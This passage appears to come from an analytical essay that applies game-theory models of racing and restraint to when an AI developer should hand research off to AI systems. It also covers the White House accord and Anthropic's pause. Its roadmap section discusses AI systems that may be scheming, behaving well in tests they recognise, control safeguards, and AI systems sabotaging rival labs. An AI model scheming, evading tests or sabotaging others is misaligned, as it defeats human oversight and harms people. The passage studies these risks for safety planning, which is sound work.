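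These choices depend on the cost that states perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, and point to open letters by researchers, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI poses risks to humanity. This is evidence of concern, but C is a ratio, and the belief that winning matters may have grown just as fast.

### Racing, pacing or either

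In these models each player chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the second of Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 models, lets two firms change speed whenever they like. Safety advances on its own at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm at full speed. Both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, but only while the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety. For a handoff, one can think of the safety level as the most capable system that current assurance methods could clear.

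Each firm's profit grows with its own progress at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. If safety advances at a fraction g of full speed, the outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

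As an invented example, suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 4 percent a month, the same progress by its rival lowers that profit by 3 percent, and safety advances at half speed. Profits grow by 1 percent a month if both firms race and by 0.5 percent if both keep pace with safety, so racing together is better for the firms if the hazard is below 0.5 percent a month. The upper cutoff is 2 percent, the monthly growth a leader gives up if it alone slows to the pace of safety. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 1 percent.

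A leader can gain by slowing alone because the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm. While the leader holds back, nobody is exposed to the danger until the rival catches up and passes the leader. In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind continues at full speed until it draws level, so the leader has to be willing to lose its lead. Once they are level, both firms keep pace with safety.

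When the hazard is between the cutoffs, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. In an example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader with a small lead gets 0.345 per unit of its present profit if it races immediately. If it slows down and the rival races on after catching up, it gets 0.340. If both firms then keep pace with safety, it gets about 0.37. The possible loss from trusting the rival is much smaller than the possible gain, so in this example the leader should slow down if it sees more than about a one-in-six chance that the rival will keep pace with safety.

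Restraint becomes harder to sustain if safety has fallen far behind. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 2 percent, if the hazard is 1 percent a month and the discount rate is 2 percent, two level firms would pause for up to 23 months to let safety catch up. If safety needed longer than that, they would race. In Gan's single-lab scenario, the hazard starts at 0.5 percent a month and rises steeply, which would favour pacing later on. But by the time the danger is obvious, safety may be so far behind that the firms don't think a pause is worthwhile.

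Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit, so concern for the public would make pacing easier. They show that firms can support pacing by threatening to race forever if anyone starts racing. For two firms that are level, and for hazards up to the upper cutoff, the threat works exactly when both firms prefer pacing together to racing together.

All of these models include a catastrophe that hurts everyone. Tan's differs from the others in assuming that a player cannot make the catastrophe less likely by waiting. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses might still win and develop safely. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader's pause removes the danger for a while and can lead to lasting restraint. To judge which model fits, a developer should ask how waiting another three months would change the total risk. If it is the only developer near the minimum handoff capability,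 waiting probably lowers that risk a good deal. If four others are equally close and determined to go first, Tan's assumption may be nearly right.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan's multi-lab model lies between these positions. Each of three labs creates a third of the danger, so one lab's restraint removes some of it. But each lab chooses its speed only once, so it cannot later reward others for slowing down or punish them for racing.

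The table shows what happens if one lab commits to spending a smaller share of its computing power on research and the other two adjust. When all three race, each spends 50 percent on research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three must use that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
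| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

A lab that adopts the limit alone achieves 27 to 30 percent of the reduction that the limit would achieve as a common rule. That is a lot of safety for one company to provide, but the company almost gives up the race by doing so. A voluntary agreement to use the lowest share would not hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up again.

Rivals do not always respond to restraint by slowing down. Gan finds that when one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow too only if the prize, divided by what a lab keeps when it loses safely, is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs, but the ratio must exceed 3 with three labs, 8 with four, and 15 with five. When one lab slows, its rivals become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution, but in a large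 field they also gain more than before from a little extra speed.

Gan's main case has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, so a small slowdown by one lab leaves the others' speed unchanged. If the runner-up kept half as much as the winner, the ratio would be 1 and the others would speed up slightly in response. A less winner-take-all race is slower overall, but rivals may be less likely to follow when one lab slows down.

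In the earlier handoff example, three developers that use Gan's values for the contest, and whose handoffs could each ruin everyone, hand off after 8.4 months at a total risk of 52 percent. If one of them waits 41 months, as it would under a common rule, the other two wait 9.0 months and the total risk falls to 37 percent. If all three waited 41 months, the total risk would be about 2.5 percent. One developer waiting alone again achieves about 30 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would, nearly all of it by making that developer's own handoff safe.

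### Publishing findings instead of limiting speed

Gan considers another way to slow the race, in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about capabilities. All labs then work from the same technology, so none can get ahead, and each fully shares the danger that its research adds to. In the model, they slow down as much as they would under a common rule, even though nothing limits their speed directly. Gan warns that in practice labs would publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals could read the findings too.

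This remedy may not carry over to a handoff. Gan's result depends on everyone reaching the finish together. Published research would give developers the same capabilities, but each could still choose its own handoff date, so they would also need to share the decision about when to stop checking their systems' work. Having the same capabilities would also leave them exactly level, and in the racing-to-the-precipice model, level teams that know each other's positions do no assurance work at all. Publishing methods of assurance, by contrast, can make every handoff safer without removing anyone's lead.

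### The White House accord and Anthropic's delay

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six AI and chip companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US President. According to Gan, each company commits to internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and puts no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

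In Gan's model, such an accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speed. It could still lower the risk by getting labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the labs would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. With a common rule on speed as well, the risk would fall to 4 percent. Gan does not model how well the audits would work. An auditor with the power to delay a handoff would matter much more than one that only reports to the board.

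Anthropic has since delayed training its next model, as Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

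If rivals carry on as before, one company's delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The delay postpones a capability's arrival only if that company would have reached it first, and then only until a rival reaches it.

But the delay should be judged by more than the date on which dangerous capabilities first appear, because six weeks of extra work can also make Anthropic's own model safer. On the handoff curve used earlier, six weeks of assurance work would lower handoff risk from 50 to about 44 percent. By Gan's figures, arriving six weeks late would modestly lower the chance of winning for one of three equal labs, from 33 to 31 percent. If a head start matters as much as in the high-κ example, where a lab with a one-year lead beats a single rival 95 percent of the time, the chance falls to 26 percent.

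A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that, besides waiting, Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This reassignment could last longer than the six-week wait and may matter more.

Amodei also wants rules that would bind other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles Amodei proposes for legislation, including outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a limit would be much closer to Gan's common rule than either the accord or the delay. It would also directly affect handoffs, because a developer whose AI systems do nearly all the work of aligning their successors has gone a long way towards automating AI research.

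*Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that Altman, Hassabis and Musk expressed support after Amodei first called for pacing in September. Such statements suggest a trust dilemma, in which each company would slow down if the others did, but they are weak evidence because a company that intended to race would also have reason to praise restraint. A rival would give stronger evidence by delaying a training run or accepting a binding limit.

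### Making restraint pay

If rivals would not wait under present incentives, a government or an agreement among developers could change those incentives. Tan considers a penalty that only the leader pays, so it does not cancel out. The penalty must equal 2D for the leader to wait until deployment is good for both players together. When D is 10, a penalty of 20 raises the prize needed for deployment from 2 to 22, and a penalty of 5 raises it to 7.

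Nobody can collect a fine after human extinction, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Tan's formula, however, charges the penalty only when deployment ends in catastrophe. If developers were certain to lose the deposit whenever they deployed without a certificate, a deposit of 10 would be enough in this example, instead of 20. To apply this penalty to a handoff, a regulator would need to define the handoff clearly enough to know when a developer had made it, which would be difficult if responsibility shifts to AI gradually.

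Sharing the prize reduces the advantage of going first. In Tan's example, the follower must receive about 45 percent of the prize when D is 10 and 49.5 percent when D is 100. Giving the follower a quarter of the prize would raise the threshold only from 2 to 4. Smaller shares help more in the racing-to-the-precipice model, where the leader has some time to spare and lower enmity makes its rival more willing to let it use that time.

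Developers also have to believe that the winner will keep its promise. Bova and colleagues point out that a company with enormous profits from AI might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They suggest a pledge that takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so that no company gives up anything by signing early. In their model, companies gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous. Developers could put the same condition on a pledge to delay their handoffs, but they would then need to know whether the others were keeping it.

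## Judging what rivals know about each other

In the racing-to-the-precipice model, knowing each other's capabilities usually makes teams take more risks. In models where firms can react to one another, restraint often depends on being able to see what the others are doing. These results concern different kinds of knowledge. A rival may or may not know:

- how capable the developer's best systems are, including unreleased ones
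- whether the developer has stopped scaling
- whether it has already handed off
- whether it is the kind of developer that would ever stop

A company can be open about one of these and secretive about the rest. Benchmark scores, for example, give rivals a rough idea of its capabilities but don't show whether people inside the company still check the systems' work.

### Seeing a rival stop

*Racing to Ruin* is mainly about whether firms can see each other stop developing their technology. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model start with equally advanced technology and advance at the same speed until they stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits. The hazard of one grows with the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped.

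To apply this to a handoff, a user can treat stopping as the moment a developer ends its scaling and prepares to hand off at the capability it has reached, and profit as whatever advantage more capable systems would give the developer.

Suppose another month of scaling raises a firm's profit by 6 percent, and the hazard starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point a month. In month 5, a firm that scales for one more month adds 6 percent to all its later profits and takes a 2.5 percent chance of losing them. In month 12, the hazard reaches 6 percent, equal to the gain. From then on, scaling lowers a firm's expected profit even if its rival has already stopped.

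Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point. The argument works backwards from the rival's response. Suppose both firms are still scaling in month 12 and one stops. The other sees this and stops too, because going on alone isn't worth the hazard. The first firm can predict this, so it knows that stopping will end the danger and leave the two firms level. Going on would be worse for it, even if the rival's technology stood still. The same reasoning works with more than two firms, since any firm that stops can count on the rest to follow.

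The firms need no agreement to stop in month 12, but that is late. Suppose a rival's progress lowers a firm's profit by 4 percent a month. When both firms scale, each gains only 2 percent a month, so both would prefer to stop together in month 4, when the hazard reaches 2 percent. The chance of a disaster by then is about 4 percent, compared with 30 percent by month 12. But if one firm stopped in month 4, the other would continue alone until month 12, so neither stops early.

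### When news travels slowly

In the next version of the model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, the rival keeps advancing and the hazard continues, while the firm that stopped makes no progress. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is not worthwhile, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is eventually certain. Equilibria in which both firms stop still exist, but nothing guarantees that the firms will reach one.

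For a constant hazard λ that is higher than the gain from scaling, Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts the critical average delay at

(λ − α + β) / (rα)

α is the monthly gain from a firm's own progress, β is the loss from its rival's, and r is the discount rate. With α at 6 percent, β at 4 percent, λ at 8 percent and r at 2.5 percent, the critical delay is 40 months. A higher hazard lengthens the critical delay because it makes racing worth less. Rivals would probably notice within three years that a leading AI company had stopped producing better models, so slow detection alone seems unlikely to keep two such companies racing forever.

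Shorter delays do less harm. Once both firms want the race to end, each prefers the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second gets slightly ahead before it learns that its rival has stopped. Both may therefore keep racing for a while. But the possible gain lasts only as long as the delay, and every extra month of racing harms both firms. Fudenberg and Koh show that once news travels fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

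### Doubt about whether a rival would ever stop

So far, each firm has been sure that the other would respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that either firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops. A real developer could behave this way without being crazy, for instance because its leaders don't believe in the danger.

The outcome depends on trust, meaning the chance each firm gives to the other being rational. There are three zones:

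- With low trust, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, even if both are in fact rational.
- With intermediate trust, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which nobody ever stops.
- With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever in any equilibrium, and the chance that they do falls quickly as trust rises.

The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to their numerical example, treating its rates as yearly. A firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers that profit by 25 percent, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The hazard rate is 1 a year, or about an 8 percent chance of disaster each month.

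| Average delay before a rival learns of a stop | Low trust | Intermediate trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | Below 7% | 7% to 30% | Above 30% |
| Two years | Below 9% | 9% to 17% | Above 17% |
| Six months | Below 8% | None | Above 8% |
| One month | Below 5% | None | Above 5% |

These thresholds are surprisingly low. A firm may stop even if it thinks its rival probably never will, because racing is worth very little when disaster is so likely. In a less extreme case, with a hazard rate of 0.6 and a discount rate of 30 percent, the threshold for a six-month delay rises from 8 to 43 percent.

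High trust in this sense doesn't mean the world is safe. If each firm has a 20 percent chance of being rational, both are rational only 4 percent of the time. In the other 96 percent of cases, at least one firm never stops, and the disaster happens anyway. A developer can therefore be right to stop even though stopping probably won't prevent a catastrophe.

### Why faster detection can backfire

Firms that doubt each other can still both stop on a date that everyone expects, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection makes the joint stop harder to sustain and stopping first more attractive.

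On the expected date, each firm is tempted to keep scaling until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Waiting is dangerous when news is slow, because the firm is exposed to the hazard for a long time before it finds out. When news is fast, waiting adds little risk, so both firms prefer to check first and neither stops. But fast news helps a firm that stops alone, because a rational rival will follow sooner.

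In the example above, suppose trust is 8.3 percent. If news takes more than about 28 months to arrive, the firms can stop together. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they race in every equilibrium, because checking is too tempting and stopping first is not yet worthwhile. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first is worthwhile and restraint is possible again.

In the example, this reversal happens only if trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. At other levels, faster detection either helps or makes no difference. The reversal is a weak argument against monitoring, but it suggests that cutting the detection delay from three years to one could do harm where cutting it to a month would not.

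### Capabilities that stay inside the company

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers what happens when firms hide their progress. A new internal model becomes public only after a fixed lag, and it starts to affect profits and risk at the same moment.

The lag lets a firm cheat on pacing. If a firm that keeps to the safe pace advances at a fraction g of full speed and the lag is L months, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but this won't remove the lead.

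The next table gives the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium in the earlier pacing example, where safety advanced at half speed. It uses Fudenberg and Koh's formula with a discount rate of 2 percent a month and a constant hazard whenever capability is ahead of safety.

| Hazard per month | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Pacing is impossible at any lag |
| 0.6% | 4.5 months |
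| 0.7% | 9 months |
| 1% | 24 months |
| 2% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the hazard is just high enough for firms to prefer pacing. If the hazard grows with capability, firms are likely to reach that point fairly early in the race. Racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

Some models may stay inside a company indefinitely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports concern among staff at both companies that some internal models are too dangerous to release. A rival that waits for public releases may never learn about such a model. The lag model also understates the problem for a handoff, because an internal system can take over alignment research and become dangerous long before anyone outside the company sees it.

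Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. One way to do this is to let an outside group such as METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, place an evaluator inside each company.

### When nobody knows how close a rival is

Openness about progress can also have the opposite effect. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) model two firms that work on an invention in secret. Each firm's version improves in random steps, and either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. When the model is applied to a handoff, a firm's progress can represent how good a handoff it could make today, and patenting can represent handing off. The model doesn't include a catastrophe that would harm both firms, so anyone applying it has to count handoff risk as part of the value of moving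 first.

In equilibrium, a firm moves once its progress passes a threshold, and that threshold falls over time. Early in the race, the rival has probably made little progress, but after a year without news it may be one step from moving, so the firm moves with less progress than it would have required earlier. A developer following this strategy would lower its standards month after month even though it had learned nothing new about its own systems.

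The threshold can fall very far during a race. Suppose steps arrive every two months on average, the discount rate is 2.5 percent a month, payoffs are proportional to progress, and the firm that comes second gets nothing. Under Hopenhayn and Squintani's formulas, the threshold is then about 20 average steps at the start, roughly what a firm without a rival would choose, and slightly less than one step late in the race.

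If both firms could see each other's progress, they would do even worse. In the same example, one of them would move by the time their combined progress passed about 1.9 steps. Each firm fears that the other is about to move, so it becomes willing to move earlier, which makes the other more afraid. Secrecy slows this spiral because neither firm knows whether the other is close to its threshold. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that races last longer on average when progress is private. A team that shared the payoff would still wait longer than competing firms do late in the race.

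Test results can be secret too. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (*Negative results in science*, 2021) study two players who receive separate evidence about the same risky project and compete to invest first. When the evidence is private, investing first is a bad sign, because the other player may have held back after receiving bad news. Players therefore wait for more evidence of their own before investing.

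This could easily apply to a handoff, since developers use similar methods and a flaw in one company's systems may exist in another's. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a study by Krieger, which found that drug companies were more likely to drop a project after a rival gave up on a similar one, even though they then had less reason to fear being beaten. Similarly, a developer that published a failed alignment test might make its rivals more careful. But if every developer had to publish failures, a long period without any would be good news and could lead to earlier handoffs.

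### Why the models disagree about information

Information slows a race when it lets a firm respond to a rival's restraint, but usually speeds it up when it shows only that a rival is close. In the precipice model, teams may learn that another team is just behind them, but they can't wait in response to seeing another team wait. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can expect a rational rival to see this and stop too.

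The fact that one model is static and the other dynamic does not fully explain the difference. Hopenhayn and Squintani's firms can also react at any time, but seeing each other's progress makes them hurry. Only one firm can take the patent, so if one waits, the other gains nothing by waiting as well. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, once the danger is high enough, a firm whose rival has stopped prefers to stop too.

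Knowledge of rivals' capabilities can speed up a race if it shows that they are close, or slow it if it reveals a large gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with historical cases. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given the US satellite programme a low priority. The launch showed that the Soviet Union was ahead in a close race. The United States hurried its own programme, failed in a test that December and succeeded in January. By contrast, most countries without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind the nuclear powers. Many of them, including Argentina and Brazil, have the technical ability to build weapons but choose not to race.

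They use South Africa as their example of secrecy in a close race. It hid its nuclear weapons programme, built its first weapon in 1979 and had made five more by 1990 without setting off a race. This case is less convincing than Sputnik, because rivals might not have raced against South Africa even if they had known about the programme.

The effect of revealing capabilities can also change during a race. Publicity is most dangerous when small leads reliably decide who wins, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that small leads became more decisive as the race for the atomic bomb went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments understood much better what the work required, and the United States greatly increased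 its spending.

AI developers may go through a similar change as they learn what a successful handoff requires. Publishing capabilities could be fairly harmless while nobody knows which approach will work, then become dangerous once several companies know they are a few months from the minimum handoff capability. A disclosure rule that works well now would need review before then.

### A handoff that nobody sees

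A patent or a product launch is public, but a handoff happens inside a company and may be gradual, so rivals may learn about it late or not at all.

In the earlier worked example, a developer facing one rival hands off after 12.8 months at a risk of 14 percent. If handoffs were public, the developer would know at that point whether the rival had already handed off. If they stay secret, there is a 32 percent chance that the rival has already done so without the developer knowing.

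If the first handoff settles everything, the developer's best date doesn't depend on whether it can tell that a rival has already succeeded, because its decision matters only if it is still first. But if its own handoff could cause a catastrophe even after a rival had succeeded, the developer would be taking a 14 percent risk to win a race that was already over. Across all cases, this could add up to about four percentage points of avoidable risk. The developer could stop if it learned of the rival's success and trusted the rival with the result.

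Secrecy can also make a developer race against a rival who is not close. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. A developer may also not know that a secret rival exists. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, study players whose presence stays secret until they move. They find that this secrecy tends to reduce the losses from hurrying, and that competition does not steadily intensify or weaken over time.

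A visible stop is also harder to interpret before a handoff than in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops is out of the race for good. A developer that stops scaling at the minimum handoff capability may be only a few months from handing off, and the handoff will probably restart capability growth. A rival that learns of the stop might relax or might decide it has to hurry. To reassure the rival, the developer would also need to show that people are still checking its systems' work and that it won't hand off without notice.

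Fudenberg and Koh's backward argument depends on each stop being permanent. If firms can resume, the threat to do so might keep them racing past month 12 in the example, or might support an earlier stop that both prefer. The month 12 result therefore applies to permanent stops and shouldn't be taken as a limit on a real race.

If the danger remains after firms stop scaling, they face the present hazard whether or not they continue, so the decision to stop depends on how much further scaling would add to it. With a discount rate of 2.5 percent a month, Fudenberg and Koh's modified rule implies that a firm past month 12 in the example would never stop, because the existing danger has left it with little expected future profit to lose by adding to the risk. This is another reason to do assurance work early, before the systems become dangerous to run.

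### Which disclosures buy time

A developer that wants its rivals to wait should not simply publish everything it knows. The following table is a judgment based on these models and applies to developers that have not yet handed off.

| What a developer reveals | Likely effect on rivals' handoffs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It has stopped scaling, and rivals would soon learn if it resumed | Later | Rivals can return the restraint |
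| People still check its systems' work | Later | Rivals have less reason to fear that a handoff has already begun |
| It has kept earlier promises to stop at some cost to itself | Later | Rivals have more reason to believe that it will stop again |
| It is far ahead or far behind | Usually later | The leader has time, and those behind gain less by hurrying |
| It is level with its rivals | Usually earlier | A small cut in assurance work could decide the race |
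| It has nearly finished its assurance work | Earlier | Rivals fear that it is about to hand off |
| A test found a flaw that other systems may share | Later | Rivals have reason to doubt their own systems |

Some of these facts are hard to disclose separately. A developer can't easily prove that it has stopped scaling without revealing something about its capabilities, and detailed evidence that people still check its systems' work may show how much assurance work is left. An outside evaluator could review all the evidence and tell rivals only whether the developer is still holding its capability constant and whether people still check the work. Rivals could then respond to restraint without learning exactly how close the race is.

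For this to work, the evaluator has to report quickly and rivals have to trust the reports. A developer with a three-month lead gets little reassurance from an annual audit. The companies would also need a shared test for when a handoff has begun, such as the first time a system chooses how to train its successor without a person reviewing the choice. Otherwise, each company could keep reporting that no handoff has begun while its staff check less and less of the AI's work.

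## Turning a lead into a handoff schedule

In the racing-to-the-precipice model, a developer wins if it hands off just before its nearest rival. In practice, its AI systems also need part of the lead after the handoff, so the developer has to divide its lead between assurance work before the handoff and time for those systems after it.

Greenblatt and Larsen (2026) set out one way to do this in the alignment roadmap for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The roadmap covers a less fortunate case, in which one responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months and will slow down for several of those months, but its rivals keep going. Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft and think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even for a company that follows it.

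### From scaling to handoff

The roadmap has four phases:

1. **Preparation.** This phase has already begun. It lasts until AI makes the labour that goes into AI research about three times as productive.
2. **Mitigation and elicitation.** The company keeps scaling and uses its systems for safety research. They may now be scheming, so it also keeps them under control, with safeguards that would stop them if they were. Elicitation means getting a system's best work out of it, which is hardest on tasks where people can't easily check the result.
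3. **Pause.** At the minimum handoff capability, the company stops making its systems more capable in general. It spends most of its remaining lead on assurance work.
4. **After the handoff.** The AI systems use the rest of the lead to manage outside dangers and align their successors.

Nobody knows exactly where the minimum handoff capability lies. Redwood Research puts it somewhat above the point where AI can fully automate AI research. Larsen estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that systems at that level would speed up AI research by 5 to 100 times, so a company could easily pause too early or too late.

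The roadmap puts the pause this late because stronger systems can do more safety work in a month. It also assumes the danger before then is fairly low if control works. Gan's single-lab model favours an earlier pause, even if safety research becomes three times as productive along the way. The roadmap's later pause makes more sense if AI raises that productivity much further, or if much of what researchers learn from weak systems doesn't apply to strong ones.

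If control stopped working before AIs reached the minimum capability for a handoff, Greenblatt and Larsen would probably still keep scaling. They think having more time to make the handoff safe is worth some early risk of losing control. They would pause before the minimum if the lead were long enough to still leave plenty of time there. They would also slow down earlier if rivals were advancing mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, because the slowdown would then slow them too and barely shrink the lead. They would scale further before handing off if people could still control the stronger systems and get much more safety work out of them.

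Much of the work during the pause would go into ruling out scheming, because a schemer would behave well in any test it recognised. Researchers would build models that resemble schemers and use them to test ways of detecting and preventing scheming. They would also test whether the systems do good work where nobody can check the answer, for example by seeing if they can rediscover unpublished research. They would then retrain the systems on some of these tests and hold back others, to see whether the improvement carries over to the tests they held back.

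Redwood Research would end the pause when another month would be more useful to the AI systems than to the people preparing them. It would not delay the handoff long for flaws that would show up quickly and do little harm, since people could work alongside the AI systems until those flaws appeared. It thinks that if almost no time were left, handing off to systems that were probably scheming might still make sense.

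### How much lead the AI systems need

Redwood Research guesses that well-prepared AI systems would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, though it put a question mark after the figure. The guess assumes that the handoff itself has gone well, so it leaves out the risk that the systems were scheming all along.

The systems need a lead because, unlike a reckless rival, they have to keep their successors aligned while making them more capable. Redwood Research calls this extra effort, relative to the effort that goes into capability, the deference-goodness tax.

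Suppose a rival at full speed would take T months to get from the minimum handoff capability to systems powerful enough to settle the outcome. If the alignment tax adds a fraction τ to the work, the leader's systems would take (1 + τ)T months, so they need a lead of τT months to finish no later than the rival.

If T is two months and the tax is 50 percent, they need one month. But Redwood Research also considers a tax of ten times the effort spent on capability, which would require 20 months. Redwood expects the tax to fall eventually, because alignment research depends more on thinking and less on computing power than capability research does, and thinking will become plentiful.

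The AI systems may also be able to gain time. They could negotiate with rivals, help governments enforce an agreement or give away better alignment methods. Greenblatt and Larsen list four ways in which the systems might prevent a rival from creating a misaligned superintelligence:

- They find an alignment method cheap enough for rivals to adopt.
- They stay ahead of every rival.
- Governments restrain the rivals.
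- The leader sabotages the rivals.

Sabotage could amount to a company seizing power, so a developer that hopes to rely on it is planning a different kind of disaster.

### A six-month lead

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company reaches the minimum handoff capability six months before its only rival. Its handoff risk after t months of assurance work is again 0.5e^(−0.1t). If the handoff goes well and x months of lead remain, the AI systems cope with outside dangers with probability 1 − 10^(−x). That is 90 percent with one month left, 99 percent with two and zero with none. The chance that everything goes well is then:

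(1 − 0.5e^(−0.1t)) × (1 − 10^(−(6 − t)))

This is highest when t is 4.3 months, which gives the following schedule:

- **Month 0:** The company stops scaling and starts assurance work on the system it has.
- **Around month 4:** It gives the system a trial project. By Redwood Research's rule of a fifth of the time after the handoff, this lasts about ten days.
- **Month 4.3:** It hands off at a risk of 33 percent.
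- **Month 6:** The rival reaches the minimum handoff capability. By then the company's AI systems have had 1.7 months to prepare.

The chance of success is 66 percent. It would be 63 percent if the company left either one or three months for its systems, so the exact split matters little within that range.

| Lead | Assurance work | Lead left for the AI systems | Handoff risk | Chance that all goes well |
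|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 1 month | 50% | 45% |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 43% | 55% |
| 6 months | 4.3 months | 1.7 months | 33% | 66% |
| 12 months | 10 months | 2 months | 18% | 81% |

The AI systems need only slightly more time when the lead is long, so nearly all of the extra time goes to assurance work. A company with a lead of less than about 1.4 months should hand off immediately.

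If the systems need three months instead of one to have a 90 percent chance of coping, the company with a six-month lead should hand off after only 2.6 months of assurance work. Its chance of success then falls to 57 percent.

Companies will also be unsure how long their lead is. If leads of four and eight months are equally likely, the best plan is to hand off after 2.7 months, which gives a 60 percent chance of success. A company that planned for the average of six months would do 4.3 months of assurance work, run out of time in half the cases, and have only a 34 percent chance of success.

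With the stopping rule, by contrast, a small error in the date added little risk, because the rival was equally likely to arrive in any month. When a rival is close behind on a predictable path, handing off too late is much worse than handing off too early. The example exaggerates this difference by assuming certain failure once the lead is gone. A rival at the minimum handoff capability might still need time to become dangerous.

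### Why hand off to weaker systems

Redwood Research prefers a handoff near the minimum capability partly because weaker systems are less likely to be scheming, less able to hide it, and easier for people to oversee during training. A company can therefore trust its tests more.

Larger models might scheme less, though. Some bad behaviour comes from mislabelled training data and badly designed training tasks. A model that needs fewer examples could be trained on a smaller, better set, and people could grade its work more carefully. Redwood Research acknowledges that more capable systems might also be better at the work after the handoff, and that the trade-off would be hard for a company to estimate. It still leans towards weaker systems, partly because companies are already biased towards scaling.

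Another reason is that people are likely to be the bottleneck. Suppose a job after the handoff would take people 20 months. A system working 20 times as fast would finish it in one month, and one working 500 times as fast in just over a day. If people first need four months to make the handoff safe, the whole process takes five months with the slower system and about four with the faster one. Saving about a month is a modest gain for trusting a much more capable system, and the weaker system can decide whether to build the stronger one.

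This reasoning fails if the weaker system would improve itself slowly and a stronger one much faster, which Redwood Research considers unlikely. It also assumes that people limit the pace of safety research before the handoff. If people could quickly understand and check the work of stronger systems, more scaling before the handoff could speed up assurance work too.

The case for handing off at all, instead of keeping people in charge, depends on how much work it would take to prepare for outside dangers. Suppose a rival is three months from AI that rapidly improves itself, and preparing for this would take today's researchers 25 to 125 years, or 100 to 500 times as long as the three-month lead. AI systems that think 50 times as fast as people might just finish in time, if having 100,000 copies instead of 1,000 researchers sped up the work by another 10 to 20 times.

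If people had to check every step, the speedup might be only about tenfold, even with techniques such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. The company would then have to choose between handing off and leaving most of the work undone.

These figures are guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. If the work were only ten times as long as the lead, AI systems under human oversight could do it and no handoff would be necessary. Some of the work, such as negotiating with governments, also has to go at human speed, however fast the systems are.

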